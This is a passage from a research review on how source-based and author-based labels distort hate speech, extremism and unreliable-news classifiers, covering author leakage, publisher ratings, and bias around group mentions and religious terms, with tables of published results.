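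But the objection is stronger for sexism than for racism. On racism, the profile alone was nearly useless, with an F1 score of 0.6 out of 100, and adding it to the text raised the score only from 72.3 to 75.1. Mishra and colleagues suggest this is because some of the racist authors had no connections in the network, while others had also written sexist tweets or were close to authors who had written neither kind. About 400 authors without connections all received the same blank profile, so the classifier couldn't use it to tell them apart. Most of the gain came on sexism, where F1 rose by more than ten points. There, two accounts wrote over 70% of the tweets, and ordinary cross-validation puts the same accounts in both the training and the test data. Mishra and colleagues' results don't separate the improvement that came from these two accounts from the improvement that came from real communities.

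Chaudhry and Lease set out to show that an author's history is useful, but they in effect tested the objection. They gave a classifier up to 20 of each author's recent tweets along with the tweet to be judged. Nearly all the racist tweets were gone, so the task was to tell sexist tweets from the rest.

| Macro F1 | Text only | With author's recent tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy data, split by tweet | 80.3 | 87.6 |
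| Waseem and Hovy data, split by user | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Davidson data, split by tweet | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Davidson data, split by user | 68.8 | 68.6 |

On the Waseem and Hovy data, adding the tweet history raised the classifier's score by 7.3 points when it had already seen other tweets by the same people, and by 2.5 points when it had not. About two thirds of the benefit therefore disappeared with new authors, as Wiegand and colleagues would expect. On the Davidson data, the history made almost no difference, possibly because over a quarter of those tweets came from users with five or fewer recent tweets available.

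In the text-only column, splitting by user lowered the score by 19 points on the Waseem and Hovy data but by only about one on the Davidson data. Author leakage, in which a model predicts the label by recognising the writer, can therefore be severe in one dataset and negligible in another from the same platform. Its severity depends largely on how the dataset's builders collected their examples. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) notes that some builders look for users who often post hate and then gather those users' whole timelines. This method almost guarantees a skew.

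### Newer models

Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*. They trained BERT to detect hate speech, once on the 9,523 Waseem and Hovy tweets they could still obtain and once on Reddit comments. They then tested whether a simple second classifier could identify a text's author from BERT's internal representation of the text.

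The second classifier identified the right author among the ten most frequent on Twitter 88.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for always guessing the most frequent one. Accuracy was already 84.0% with BERT's representations from before any training on hate speech. Among 25 Reddit authors, accuracy was 40.7% before that training and 39.8% after. A general language model evidently captures a good deal about who is writing, and training it to detect hate added to this only on Twitter, where a few authors dominated the hateful tweets.

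A model's representations can contain the author's identity without its decisions depending on it. Meisenbacher and colleagues also found that the author accounted for 61% of the variation in the Twitter model's scores and 22% on Reddit. Some of that variation is legitimate, since even a perfect detector would give higher scores to people who post more hate.

BERT is much older and smaller than today's models, so these figures may not carry over to them. But today's models do react to style. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku label news comments that human raters had already judged. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Yue compared comments rather than authors, so the study doesn't measure author leakage. But someone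 who habitually addresses other people directly would presumably attract many more false flags, and stylometry relies on function words like "you".

Research on other labels now accounts for the problem, though not consistently. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for predicting whether posts are helpful, never divides a user's posts between the training and test data. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) reports that many studies on detecting mental illness from social media still include the same people in both.

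### Whether to publish who wrote what

Checking for author leakage requires knowing which texts share an author. Arango and colleagues asked the makers of two datasets for this information. Davidson and colleagues supplied it, but the SemEval organisers refused, citing users' privacy under European data protection law and, more importantly, the principle that hate speech detection should be about language, not users.

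The principle is a reasonable statement of what a classifier should judge, but withholding author information undermines it, because evaluators need that information to check whether a classifier has learned language or users. The organisers' own data also depended partly on users: Yin and Zubiaga list "identified haters" among the sources of the tweets. Arango and colleagues reply that hate speech detection is also about users, but this is a stronger claim than they need. Their experiments show that evaluators need to know who wrote what, not that a classifier should.

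The privacy concern is harder to dismiss. Replacing usernames with arbitrary numbers would still let researchers split the data by author, but anyone can search for the text of a public post and may find who wrote it. Removing the numbers doesn't fully protect people either. Meisenbacher and colleagues trained another BERT model to identify authors from text alone, and it chose correctly among ten Twitter authors 87% of the time. Among 25 Reddit authors, it was right only 19% of the time, compared with 16% for always guessing the most frequent author, so the risk varies a great deal.

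Arango and colleagues' minimum request avoids most of this because it requires no identifiers. They ask dataset makers to disclose whether a large share of the messages comes from the same users. A table of how many harmful and harmless texts each anonymous author contributed would have revealed the problem in the Waseem and Hovy data in 2016. In 2020, Vidgen and Derczynski found that only four of the datasets they reviewed fully described who had written the content.

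## News articles labelled by their publisher

Waseem and Hovy had people judge each tweet, but the tweets came from too few authors. In many datasets of unreliable news, nobody judges the individual articles. The datasets' builders look up a rating of each news outlet and use it as the training label for every article the outlet publishes.

### From an outlet's rating to an article's label

NELA-GT, a widely used series of news datasets, supports this method. For the first release, *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, along with ratings of the outlets by eight organisations. They suggest using the ratings as proxies for article labels, mainly to save time. Experts may not finish checking articles until the news is out of date, whereas an outlet's rating can label an article as soon as it appears. They also point out that fact-checkers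 concentrate on articles that get a lot of attention, and that propaganda can mislead without making false claims.

The next release, *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020), used a rule to turn ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news outlets, into labels. An outlet is "unreliable" if MBFC lists it as a source of conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, or rates its factual reporting low or very low. An outlet with a "mixed" factual rating is labelled mixed, and one with a high or very high rating is labelled reliable. The release contains 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets. MBFC had rated 76% of those outlets, so all the article labels are based on about 200 judgements.

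The choice of ratings depended partly on whether they were free. The 2019 release dropped those of NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites, after NewsGuard put them behind a paywall. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) kept only MBFC's ratings because they were the most complete set openly available. *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) had 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of which had an MBFC label.

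Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) give an example of a misleading label in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*. In September 2018 the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a failed US Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million for tricking him into appearing on a television show. They consider the article reliable and very similar to what highly rated outlets such as the BBC published that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because MBFC rated the Daily Mail's factual reporting low. When two outlets with opposite ratings cover the same event accurately, a classifier has little besides house style to tell their articles apart. This is probably common, because low-rated sites often reprint material from agencies such as the Associated Press, as Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) note in *High level of correspondence across different news domain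 quality rating sets*.

### How much of the score comes from recognising outlets

Zhou and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers could label articles by recognising their outlets. They used the 2018 articles with the 2019 labels, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. One classifier used word counts from the headlines. The others used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model similar to BERT, on either the headline alone or the headline and the article.

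They tested each classifier first on a random split of the articles, then on a split in which no outlet appeared in both the training and the test data. For a third test, they reused the random split but shuffled the labels among the outlets. Each outlet's articles still shared one label, but the label was no longer related to reliability.

| Accuracy (%) | Random split | No shared outlets | Random split, shuffled labels |
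|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, headline | 77.45 | 67.18 | 66.29 |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.22 | 70.40 | 74.37 |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.94 | 80.36 | 95.04 |

With shuffled labels, a model can do well only by identifying which outlet an article came from and memorising that outlet's label. RoBERTa still scored 95.04%, within two points of its score on the real labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models are memorising sites instead of doing the real task.

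That goes slightly further than the experiment, which shows that RoBERTa could get almost its whole score by memorising outlets, but not that it learned nothing else from the real labels. The headline results suggest that it did. If the classifiers only recognised outlets, shuffled labels would be as easy to learn as real ones, but both headline classifiers did about 11 points worse on shuffled labels, so headlines from outlets with the same rating must have something in common. The full model's 80.36% on unfamiliar outlets is also well above chance.

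It is less clear what carries over to an unfamiliar outlet. The full model's accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five different divisions of the outlets. Zhou and colleagues suspected that it did well on outlets resembling ones it had seen, so they compared outlets using RoBERTa's internal representations of their articles. The ten outlets it classified best were much closer to training outlets with the same label than to those with the opposite label, and the difference was smaller for the ten it classified worst. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the representations came from the classifier itself, and an outlet it classifies correctly will tend to be near others with the same label whatever the reason. Their warning still seems right that new unreliable sites probably won't look like the old ones, so accuracy on them may be at the low end of the range.

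The test without shared outlets is also the one that matters in practice, because a platform needs a classifier only for outlets that nobody has rated. If an outlet is already on the platform's list of rated outlets, the platform can look up the publisher.

The results are better for rating whole outlets. When Zhou and colleagues labelled each outlet by a vote across the predictions for its articles, the full model got 85% of unfamiliar outlets right, compared with 69% for always guessing the more common label. The training label suits this task because it also describes the outlet. But accuracy was lower for outlets with fewer than 100 articles, which includes any new site, and the model's errors on individual articles were concentrated in political news, where people have the most reason to mislead.

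### Partisan style and false claims

A small corpus labelled by both publisher and content helps to show what a classifier can pick up from an outlet's style. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles that nine publishers put out over seven weekdays before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream and six were hyperpartisan, or extremely one-sided, with three on the left and three on the right. An article counted as hyperpartisan if its publisher did. The "fake" label depended on the article's content, which five BuzzFeed News journalists had checked claim by claim, and it included articles that mixed true and false claims.

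The classifier used features of style such as common function words, sequences of parts of speech and readability scores. It separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for calling everything hyperpartisan. The test publishers were not in the training data, so the classifier had found a style that hyperpartisan publishers share. Style was little help in telling fake from real within the hyperpartisan articles, where the best F1 score was 0.46, compared with 0.56 for calling everything fake.

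The journalists' counts also show how well the publisher predicts whether an article is fake. Excluding pieces with no factual claims, 291 of the 749 articles from the hyperpartisan publishers were fake, compared with 8 of the 814 from the mainstream ones. Labelling every article from the hyperpartisan publishers as fake would have caught 97% of the fake articles, but 458 of the 749 labelled articles would have been mostly true. That is a precision of 39%, more than double the 17% for comments by blocked Wikipedia users.

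### The SemEval contest: 645 articles against 600,000

*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that compared publisher and article labels on a larger scale. Teams had to detect hyperpartisan articles and received two training sets. One had 600,000 articles, each given its publisher's label, plus 150,000 more for validation. The other had 645 articles, each rated by three people. Each kind of label also had a hidden test set, which contained no publishers from the matching training set.

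The small set of 645 articles was more useful for training than the publisher-labelled set. On the 628 test articles that people had labelled, half of them hyperpartisan, the top three of the 42 teams scored between 80.9% and 82.2%. All three trained their classifiers on the small set, and only one also used the publisher-labelled set, to find telling phrases. The organisers name five teams that trained only on publisher labels, and these scored between 57.8% and 72.9%.

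A team's result on one test was a poor guide to its result on the other. The team that did best on publisher labels, with 70.6%, came 27th on article labels, and the overall winner came eighth on publisher labels. In *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, Saleh, Baly and colleagues (2019) added features to a classifier trained on publisher labels. As they did, its accuracy on the 645 articles rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, while its accuracy on the publisher-labelled validation set fell from 56.7% to 51.6%. They had tuned their settings on the 645 articles, so the 76.0% probably overstates the classifier's accuracy. Still, a builder who had only publisher labels to test on would have discarded the better features.

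Kiesel and colleagues had expected the large amount of data to make up for the wrong labels. They suggest that it didn't because the wrong labels fall on the most informative articles. To learn the difference between partisanship and a publisher's style, a classifier needs balanced articles from hyperpartisan publishers and one-sided articles from balanced ones, and labelling by publisher gets all of these wrong.

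One team reported that its system improved when it first learned word representations from the text of the 600,000 publisher-labelled articles, without using the labels. Yeh (2019), in *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection*, compared article labels with publisher labels on the contest data and on a Dutch collection. Article labels gave F1 scores about 10% higher on average, but publisher labels gave higher recall, which could suit a system that passes suspicious articles to an editor.

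### The case for publisher labels

The best evidence for publisher labels comes from tests on other datasets. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on three collections whose labels nominally apply to individual articles: FakeNewsNet (largely entertainment news), ISOT (mostly political news) and one from a Kaggle contest. They then trained it again with about 408,000 NELA-GT articles added, using the publishers' ratings as labels. The table gives macro F1 on each collection's test articles.

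| Training data | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 63.1 | 43.7 | 81.6 |
| Kaggle and publisher labels | 62.9 | 57.2 | 92.7 |
| FakeNewsNet | 46.2 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| FakeNewsNet and publisher labels | 66.5 | 75.6 | 94.0 |
| ISOT | 35.4 | 22.4 | 99.9 |
| ISOT and publisher labels | 70.4 | 58.9 | 99.3 |
| Publisher labels only | 67.1 | 60.0 | 96.1 |

Adding publisher labels raised the score by an average of 27.0 points when the test articles came from a different collection than the training articles, with gains in all six comparisons. It lowered the score by an average of 0.7 points when both came from the same collection. A classifier in use will mostly process articles from outside its training collection, so the gain seems to far outweigh the loss.

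The labels themselves account for some of the gain. In another experiment, Kishi and colleagues added the same NELA-GT articles without their labels, using a method that trains the model to give steady predictions when its input changes slightly. The average score on other collections fell by 1.4 points. The experiment tested only one method of learning from unlabelled text, but the result suggests that more text alone doesn't explain the gain. Some of what publisher ratings capture also applies to outlets outside the training set.

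It is harder to say how much of that is unreliability. Four of the six comparisons involve ISOT, where all the real news comes from Reuters and the fake news comes from various other sites. Its article labels are in effect source labels, so a model can score well by recognising Reuters' style. Kishi and colleagues themselves call ISOT unsuitable for judging how well a classifier generalises. Training on ISOT alone also gives very low scores on other datasets, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The two comparisons without ISOT still show large gains, of 13.5 and 20.3 points, but the resulting scores are modest. On FakeNewsNet, where about three quarters of the articles are real, the score rose from 43.7 to 57.2, and a program that called everything real would get about 43.

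The last row of the table suggests that much of the 27-point gain comes from replacing a narrow collection with a broad one, which is evidence for wide coverage as much as for labelling by publisher. Publisher labels alone averaged 74.4 across the three collections, slightly more than the 73.3 that the combined training sets averaged on collections not used in training. The article labels from a different collection therefore added nothing. Kishi and colleagues don't report whether the outlets in NELA-GT appear in the test collections. They also had no equally large and varied set of article labels for comparison, nor does anyone else who relies on NELA-GT have one.

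A model trained on the broad NELA-GT-2019 collection scored 78.7 on other articles from that release but only 61.3 on NELA-GT-2020, which uses the same kind of rating. Kishi and colleagues mention the passage of time and the mix of media as possible causes. The mix seems more likely, because Zhou and colleagues had found no clear decline when they tested on each month of the following year. The 2020 release has about twice as many outlets, and the share of unreliable articles in the test rose from 22% to 52%.

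General language models may soon make the comparison irrelevant. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, averaged 70.7 on the three collections with no training for the task, not far below the 74.4 from publisher labels, and today's models are much stronger.

### Who rates the publishers

A publisher label also reflects the rater's idea of reliability. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine weighted criteria that add up to a score out of 100. The company calls these criteria apolitical. MBFC, as Nørregaard and colleagues described it in 2019, scored outlets on wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that ordinary users and experts often considered an outlet's politics when judging its reliability, and suggests that companies leave politics out to appear neutral.

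Raters use different criteria but mostly rank outlets in a similar order. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kiesel and colleagues combined lists of partisan publishers from MBFC and BuzzFeed News, each with several hundred entries, and found only nine disagreements.

Even when raters agree on how outlets rank, a training label needs a cut-off for "unreliable", which the ranking doesn't provide. NewsGuard's guideline is 60 out of 100. Fox News scored 57 in the ratings that Lin and colleagues used, so lowering the cut-off from 60 to 55 would change the label on every Fox News article from unreliable to reliable. The share of outlets below a given cut-off also varies between raters. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, 29% of the outlets scored by Ad Fontes Media, another rating company, fell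 below 0.60, compared with 80% of those scored by a group of professional fact-checkers. This was partly because the fact-checkers had rated only 60 outlets, most of them poor.

Some of the example ratings that Lin and colleagues publish are for political outlets, with Common Dreams and Raw Story on the left and Breitbart and Newsmax on the right.

| Outlet | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
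|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

MBFC and Ad Fontes Media both score the two left-wing outlets above the two right-wing ones, while the fact-checkers do the reverse. The Iffy Index, a list of unreliable sites, includes Breitbart, Newsmax and Fox News but neither of the left-wing outlets. The choice of rater can therefore change which side's articles are labelled unreliable in the training data, although these few examples are not enough to tell how the full sets of ratings lean.

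If right-wing outlets get lower ratings, the raters may be biased or the outlets may be worse. Fact-checks of individual articles can help separate these explanations. In the BuzzFeed data, 45% of the articles with factual content from right-wing publishers were fake, compared with 27% from left-wing publishers. Each of the three right-wing publishers had a higher rate than any of the left-wing ones, although the closest pair were only about five points apart. This suggests a real difference between these outlets in that week, but there were only six of them, and they were not chosen to represent the right or the left.

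The checkers could have had leanings of their own. BuzzFeed rotated the articles among its five journalists and got second opinions on doubtful cases, which limits the influence of any one person but not of a view they all share. Averaging several raters has the same weakness, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge about their combined scores. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another combined set, includes only raters that have committed to non-partisanship and have no known breaches. This excludes openly partisan lists but not a leaning that the remaining raters share. A stronger test would have people of different politics check articles without knowing who published them.

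### Ratings by language models

Researchers have begun to fill gaps in the ratings with language models. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could judge a news source's political bias from its web address alone. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) used a similar method. MBFC had rated 951 of the study's 3,082 British and American outlets, and GPT-4o, which could decline to answer, rated 307 more. The author checked a tenth of the new ratings and found that they either matched those of other rating services or labelled sports outlets as unbiased.

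A model given only an outlet's web address has to rely on what its training data contained about the outlet, so its answer summarizes the outlet's reputation. That data may well have included MBFC's ratings or articles that drew on them, in which case the model's agreement with MBFC is not independent confirmation.

Language models' reliability ratings of news outlets also vary with the outlets' politics. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But the models rated outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did depending on the outlets' political orientation. The comparison doesn't show whether the models or NewsGuard rated those outlets more accurately. The question matters outside research because AI providers use NewsGuard's scores, which cover more than 35,000 sources, according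 to its *News Reliability Ratings*.

Even fair ratings of outlets would not make the article labels fair. If a dataset contains more low-rated outlets from one side, that side's ordinary vocabulary becomes evidence of unreliability, as the dialect did in the worked example. Kiesel and colleagues guarded against this by taking half of their hyperpartisan articles from left-wing publishers and half from right-wing ones. The rule in NELA-GT-2019 makes no such adjustment.

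## Extremist forums as examples of harm, and the mention of identity groups

A low-rated news site still publishes many accurate articles. A white supremacist forum looks like a better source of labels, because its members gather to discuss the ideology a classifier is meant to detect. Yoder and colleagues made the most careful attempt to use such forums, and by most measures it worked. But forum members constantly talk about the groups they despise, so a classifier trained on their posts can learn to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate.

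### Building the dataset

Yoder and colleagues started with 4.3 million posts from nine collections, including archives of the forums Stormfront and Iron March, leaked chats from the group Patriot Front and a few manifestos. Over 60% of the posts came from /pol/, the politics board of 4chan, where users can show a flag beside their posts. From that board, the researchers took posts by users who had picked a Nazi, Confederate, fascist or white supremacist flag. These are known as "troll" flags, so some users were presumably joking. However, the samples the researchers read often expressed the ideology.

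Without filtering, a model would learn to label small talk as white supremacist, so the researchers dropped very short posts, which mean little out of context, and kept only the six most ideological topics. They also left out Stormfront sections such as "Computer Talk" and randomly sampled 100,000 forum posts so that forums would not swamp the other sources. That left 118,842 posts, all labelled "white supremacist".

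Their own ratings indicate roughly how many of these labels are still wrong. To choose the topics, one researcher scored sampled posts 1 if they expressed a tenet of white supremacism, −1 if they didn't and 0 if it was unclear. The highest-rated topic, about Jews and Israel, averaged 0.55, so at most 78% of its sampled posts scored 1. Four of the six topics averaged between 0.15 and 0.20, so at most 60% of their sampled posts scored 1. These estimates are loose because each topic had about twenty sampled posts, but they suggest that at least a fifth of the labels are wrong or doubtful, and probably more.

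The choice of harmless examples matters as much. If they were all news articles, the model could succeed just by telling forums from newspapers. Yoder and colleagues therefore collected 159,019 neutral posts to match the kinds of extremist text. They matched forum posts with Reddit comments from r/politics and r/Europe, articles with ordinary US news, and leaked chats with other chats. They found neutral tweets by searching for words from the extremist tweets, excluding derogatory ones. Matching the subject keeps the model from treating any talk of politics as extremist. They also matched the years where they could, because a mention of a particular election could otherwise reveal which collection a post came from.

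The last set of texts was 87,807 anti-racist texts from subreddits such as r/BlackLivesMatter, tweets by anti-racist organisations, and blog posts. These often name the same groups as the extremist posts, but support those groups. The researchers also labelled all the harmless examples by source, checking each source's general outlook but not every post.

About 84% of the white supremacist examples are forum posts, many of them from 4chan, while their neutral counterparts come from Reddit. Despite the matching, a model could get most of the labels right by recognising which website a post came from.

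### Tests on posts from the same platforms

Because of that gap, Yoder and colleagues tested their classifier on three datasets in which people had judged each post: the tweets that Alatawi and colleagues labelled, tweets from around the 2016 US election, and posts from 4chan, 8chan and the subreddit r/The_Donald. Within each dataset, the white supremacist posts and the others come from the same platforms, so recognising 4chan's style does little to tell them apart. A fourth test used 1,798 quotations from offline propaganda collected by the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that tracks antisemitism.

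The table gives ROC AUC, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training data for the models that used human labels included other posts from some or all of the three datasets. In the other columns, no model was trained on posts from the test dataset.

| Labels used in training | Mean of three datasets | Alatawi tweets | Election tweets | Fringe-forum posts | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
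| Human | 81.4 | 55.2 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| Source | 83.2 | 71.0 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 85.1 |
| Both | 86.0 | 70.0 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| Human, Alatawi tweets only | 81.6 | – | 83.9 | 81.9 | 89.1 |

Source labels did slightly better than human labels even on data familiar to the human-trained model, and much better on most of the unfamiliar data. Training on both beat training on human labels alone in every column. This is good evidence that the source-trained model learned something about white supremacism beyond the style of particular websites.

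The human-labelled set had about 11,500 distinct posts and the source-labelled set had 365,668, about 32 times as many, so the comparison doesn't show that a source label is as good as a human one. The 68.5 on propaganda also understates how well a model can do with human labels. A BERT model trained only on Alatawi and colleagues' fewer than 2,000 tweets scored 89.1, four points more than with the source labels and level with the combination. Adding the other two human-labelled datasets seems to have lowered the score, perhaps because they define white supremacism more narrowly.

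Two choices may also have made the source labels look better than they are. Yoder and colleagues kept six topics because that number gave the best results on the evaluation datasets, so the test data influenced the training data. For two of those datasets, they also left out posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech but not as white supremacist, so the results don't show how well the model distinguishes white supremacy from other kinds of hatred.

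### Naming a group as a sign of hate

Testing a model on posts from the same platform prevents it from scoring well just by recognising the platform. But white supremacist posts presumably name Jews, Black people and immigrants more often than other posts on that platform do. If so, a model that reacted only to those names would still score well.

This problem predates Yoder and colleagues' dataset. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, cite a 2018 finding by Dixon and colleagues that classifiers trained on social media tended to label "I am gay" as hate speech. The word "gay" appeared in so many hateful posts that the classifiers learned to treat it as evidence of hate. Labelling posts by community risks the same error, and the topic filter probably makes it worse. The most typical words of the two highest-rated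 topics include "jews", "israel", "blacks" and "race". Keeping only those topics removes small talk, but it also means that more of the harmful examples name a group.

The group name is a false cue for harm here, like the dialect in the worked example. Unlike dialect, which has nothing to do with harm, the name can also be real evidence, because an attack on a group usually has to identify the group. Deleting the names from the training data would therefore remove that evidence along with the false cue.

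Adding anti-racist text is a gentler remedy, because it gives the model examples of the same names in harmless posts. Yoder and colleagues tested this on 762 artificial sentences from HateCheck that mention a marginalised group without hatred, for example by praising it, quoting a slur to condemn it or using a reclaimed slur. With only neutral counterexamples, the model classified 60.5% of the sentences correctly and wrongly flagged the rest. With a similar number of counterexamples that included anti-racist text, it classified 69.2% correctly.

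But mean ROC AUC on the four other test sets fell from 84.3 to 82.8. A likely reason is that the names had helped the model on those tests. On a real platform, where harmless mentions of minorities far outnumber white supremacist posts, fewer false flags are probably worth that loss. But a filter that wrongly flags three in ten harmless mentions is still unfit to remove posts automatically. Yoder and colleagues intend theirs only for measuring how common the ideology is, and warn against using it to label individuals. Anti-racist text also covers a narrow range of harmless mentions, since someone writing about a husband or a synagogue service doesn't sound like an activist.

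A model can still be unfair even if people judge every post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups on traits such as friendliness and intelligence, then to label 56 disputed posts about those groups. For each extra point in a group's perceived competence, on an eight-point scale, people applied 3% more hate labels to posts about it. They were also less likely to disagree with other annotators about posts on groups they saw as more competent. This suggests that people are less likely to recognise hatred of groups they consider less competent, which would lead a classifier trained on their labels to miss abuse of those groups.

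Not every classifier overreacts to group names. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested four classifiers on 1,954 English and Spanish audio clips. When a clip mentioned a group, the false positive rate rose for a simple word list and for a model that received only a transcript. It fell for a version of that model that also received the audio, and for Detoxify, a text classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Correcting the transcripts made little difference, so the problem came from the classifiers rather than the transcription.

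### More data from the far right than the far left

The choice of communities also determines which politics a classifier associates with hate. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that dataset builders have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones. They conclude that most hate speech classifiers pick up right-wing styles of discourse as well as the core features of hate speech, and warn against applying such classifiers uncritically to left-wing communities. They infer this effect from how builders gathered the data and don't measure it, but the theory of source labels also predicts it.

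Because of this skew, a classifier may miss hatred expressed in an unfamiliar political vocabulary, and it may flag harmless posts by people who discuss the far right's subjects but don't share its hatred. Yoder and colleagues' data illustrates the second risk. One sample post, which they print in paraphrase, says to keep illegal immigrants out. It comes from the tweets of organisations on the Southern Poverty Law Center's list, which has a category for anti-immigration groups. Many voters who don't believe in white supremacy hold the same opinion, but the training data labels it white supremacist.

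Some of the neutral tweets probably express similar views, because the researchers searched for the same vocabulary. But they chose no source specifically to represent mainstream conservatives, though they chose anti-racist sources to represent harmless mentions of minorities. None of their tests measures how often the model flags ordinary arguments for less immigration.

Yoder and colleagues explain their choice of this ideology by citing the mass shootings in Christchurch, El Paso, Pittsburgh and Buffalo, and requests from practitioners for a tool to detect white supremacism in particular. These reasons justify building a detector for one ideology, and they note that some hate speech, such as antisemitism among Black nationalists, falls outside that ideology. But using data from one side of politics to train a general hate filter is a problem.

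### Jihadist accounts and ordinary religious language

Classifiers for jihadist content have a similar problem with religion. In *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018) define such speech partly by its speakers, who are members or fans of groups like al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIS). They searched Twitter for words such as "kuffar" (unbelievers), then identified 367 accounts from their usernames, pictures, locations and rhetoric. They automatically collected 49,311 tweets from these accounts and used all of them as examples of hate. They report checking the collection extensively, but a sample they print includes replies such as "When he comes back insha Allah".

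The harmless examples sensibly included 35,166 tweets by people who discuss the same subjects, from 66 accounts belonging to journalists, imams and other Muslims, along with 15,000 random tweets. Even so, ordinary religious words became strong signs of hate. Of the tweets containing "umma", the worldwide community of Muslims, 90% were in the hate collection, and for "sharia" the figure was 88%. The Arabic words for "mercy" and "in the name", which opens a common Muslim invocation, were also among the typical hate words. So was the crying-with-laughter emoji, which has no connection with ideology and presumably reflects how the people in the hate collection wrote.

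The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on a balanced test. The researchers' error counts imply that it flagged 84% of the hate tweets and 19% of the harmless ones. They acknowledge that real platforms have thousands of harmless tweets for every hateful one. At a ratio of a thousand to one, these rates would produce about 230 false flags for each correct one.

Tests on other material gave results that look better than they are. De Smedt and colleagues report that the classifier was 86% accurate on 50 jihadist manifestos and 450 random Wikipedia articles. But it flagged 40 manifestos and 60 Wikipedia articles, so most of what it flagged was from Wikipedia. They also tested it on some 17,000 tweets from over 100 pro-ISIS accounts, published on Kaggle, and it flagged 76%. They judged that about another 10% were fairly neutral news reports that it had correctly passed, so they raised the accuracy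 to 86%. They were right not to trust the source label there, but they corrected only for tweets the classifier had passed, so a neutral tweet that it flagged would still count as a success.

Other researchers used the same Kaggle tweets in *#ISIS vs #ActionCountersTerrorism* (2020), after manually reviewing 112 profiles and removing two, which left 16,949 tweets. For comparison, they collected tweets from counter-extremism organisations. They kept only the UK Home Office tweets that contained an extremism-related term, because the Home Office also posts about other subjects. ISIS supporters do too, but reviewing profiles doesn't identify which of their tweets are harmless.

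Source labels fit better when the task is to classify accounts. *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (2016) used 25,538 accounts that Twitter had suspended for supporting ISIS as positive examples, and a random sample of about 25,000 of their followers as negative ones. According to *Contagion dynamics of extremist propaganda in social networks* (2017), volunteers who knew Arabic had reported the suspended accounts and Twitter's staff had reviewed them. Some of the followers may have been supporters whom nobody had reported. A suspension is reasonable evidence about an account, but much weaker evidence about any one of the 3.4 million tweets the suspended accounts posted.

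Researchers in this field have criticised such shortcuts. *Studying Jihadists on Social Media* argues that Twitter datasets on jihadists suffer from biased sampling and too little checking. *Modeling Islamist Extremist Communications on Social Media using Contextual Dimensions* (2019) treats religion, ideology and hate as three separate dimensions, so that being Muslim doesn't by itself make someone look like an extremist. *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter* notes that news reports, harmless religious talk and counter-extremism messages all use radical vocabulary. Its classifiers, which consider the context of such terms, did better than those that ignore it. However, the task was to distinguish tweets by pro-ISIS users from tweets by others, so part of the gain may come from recognising the users.

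Platforms have made the same mistake in practice. During the Gaza war of May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem. Instagram's owner apologised and said it had confused the mosque with a terrorist group, The Independent reported.

### Identity-related text and AI filters

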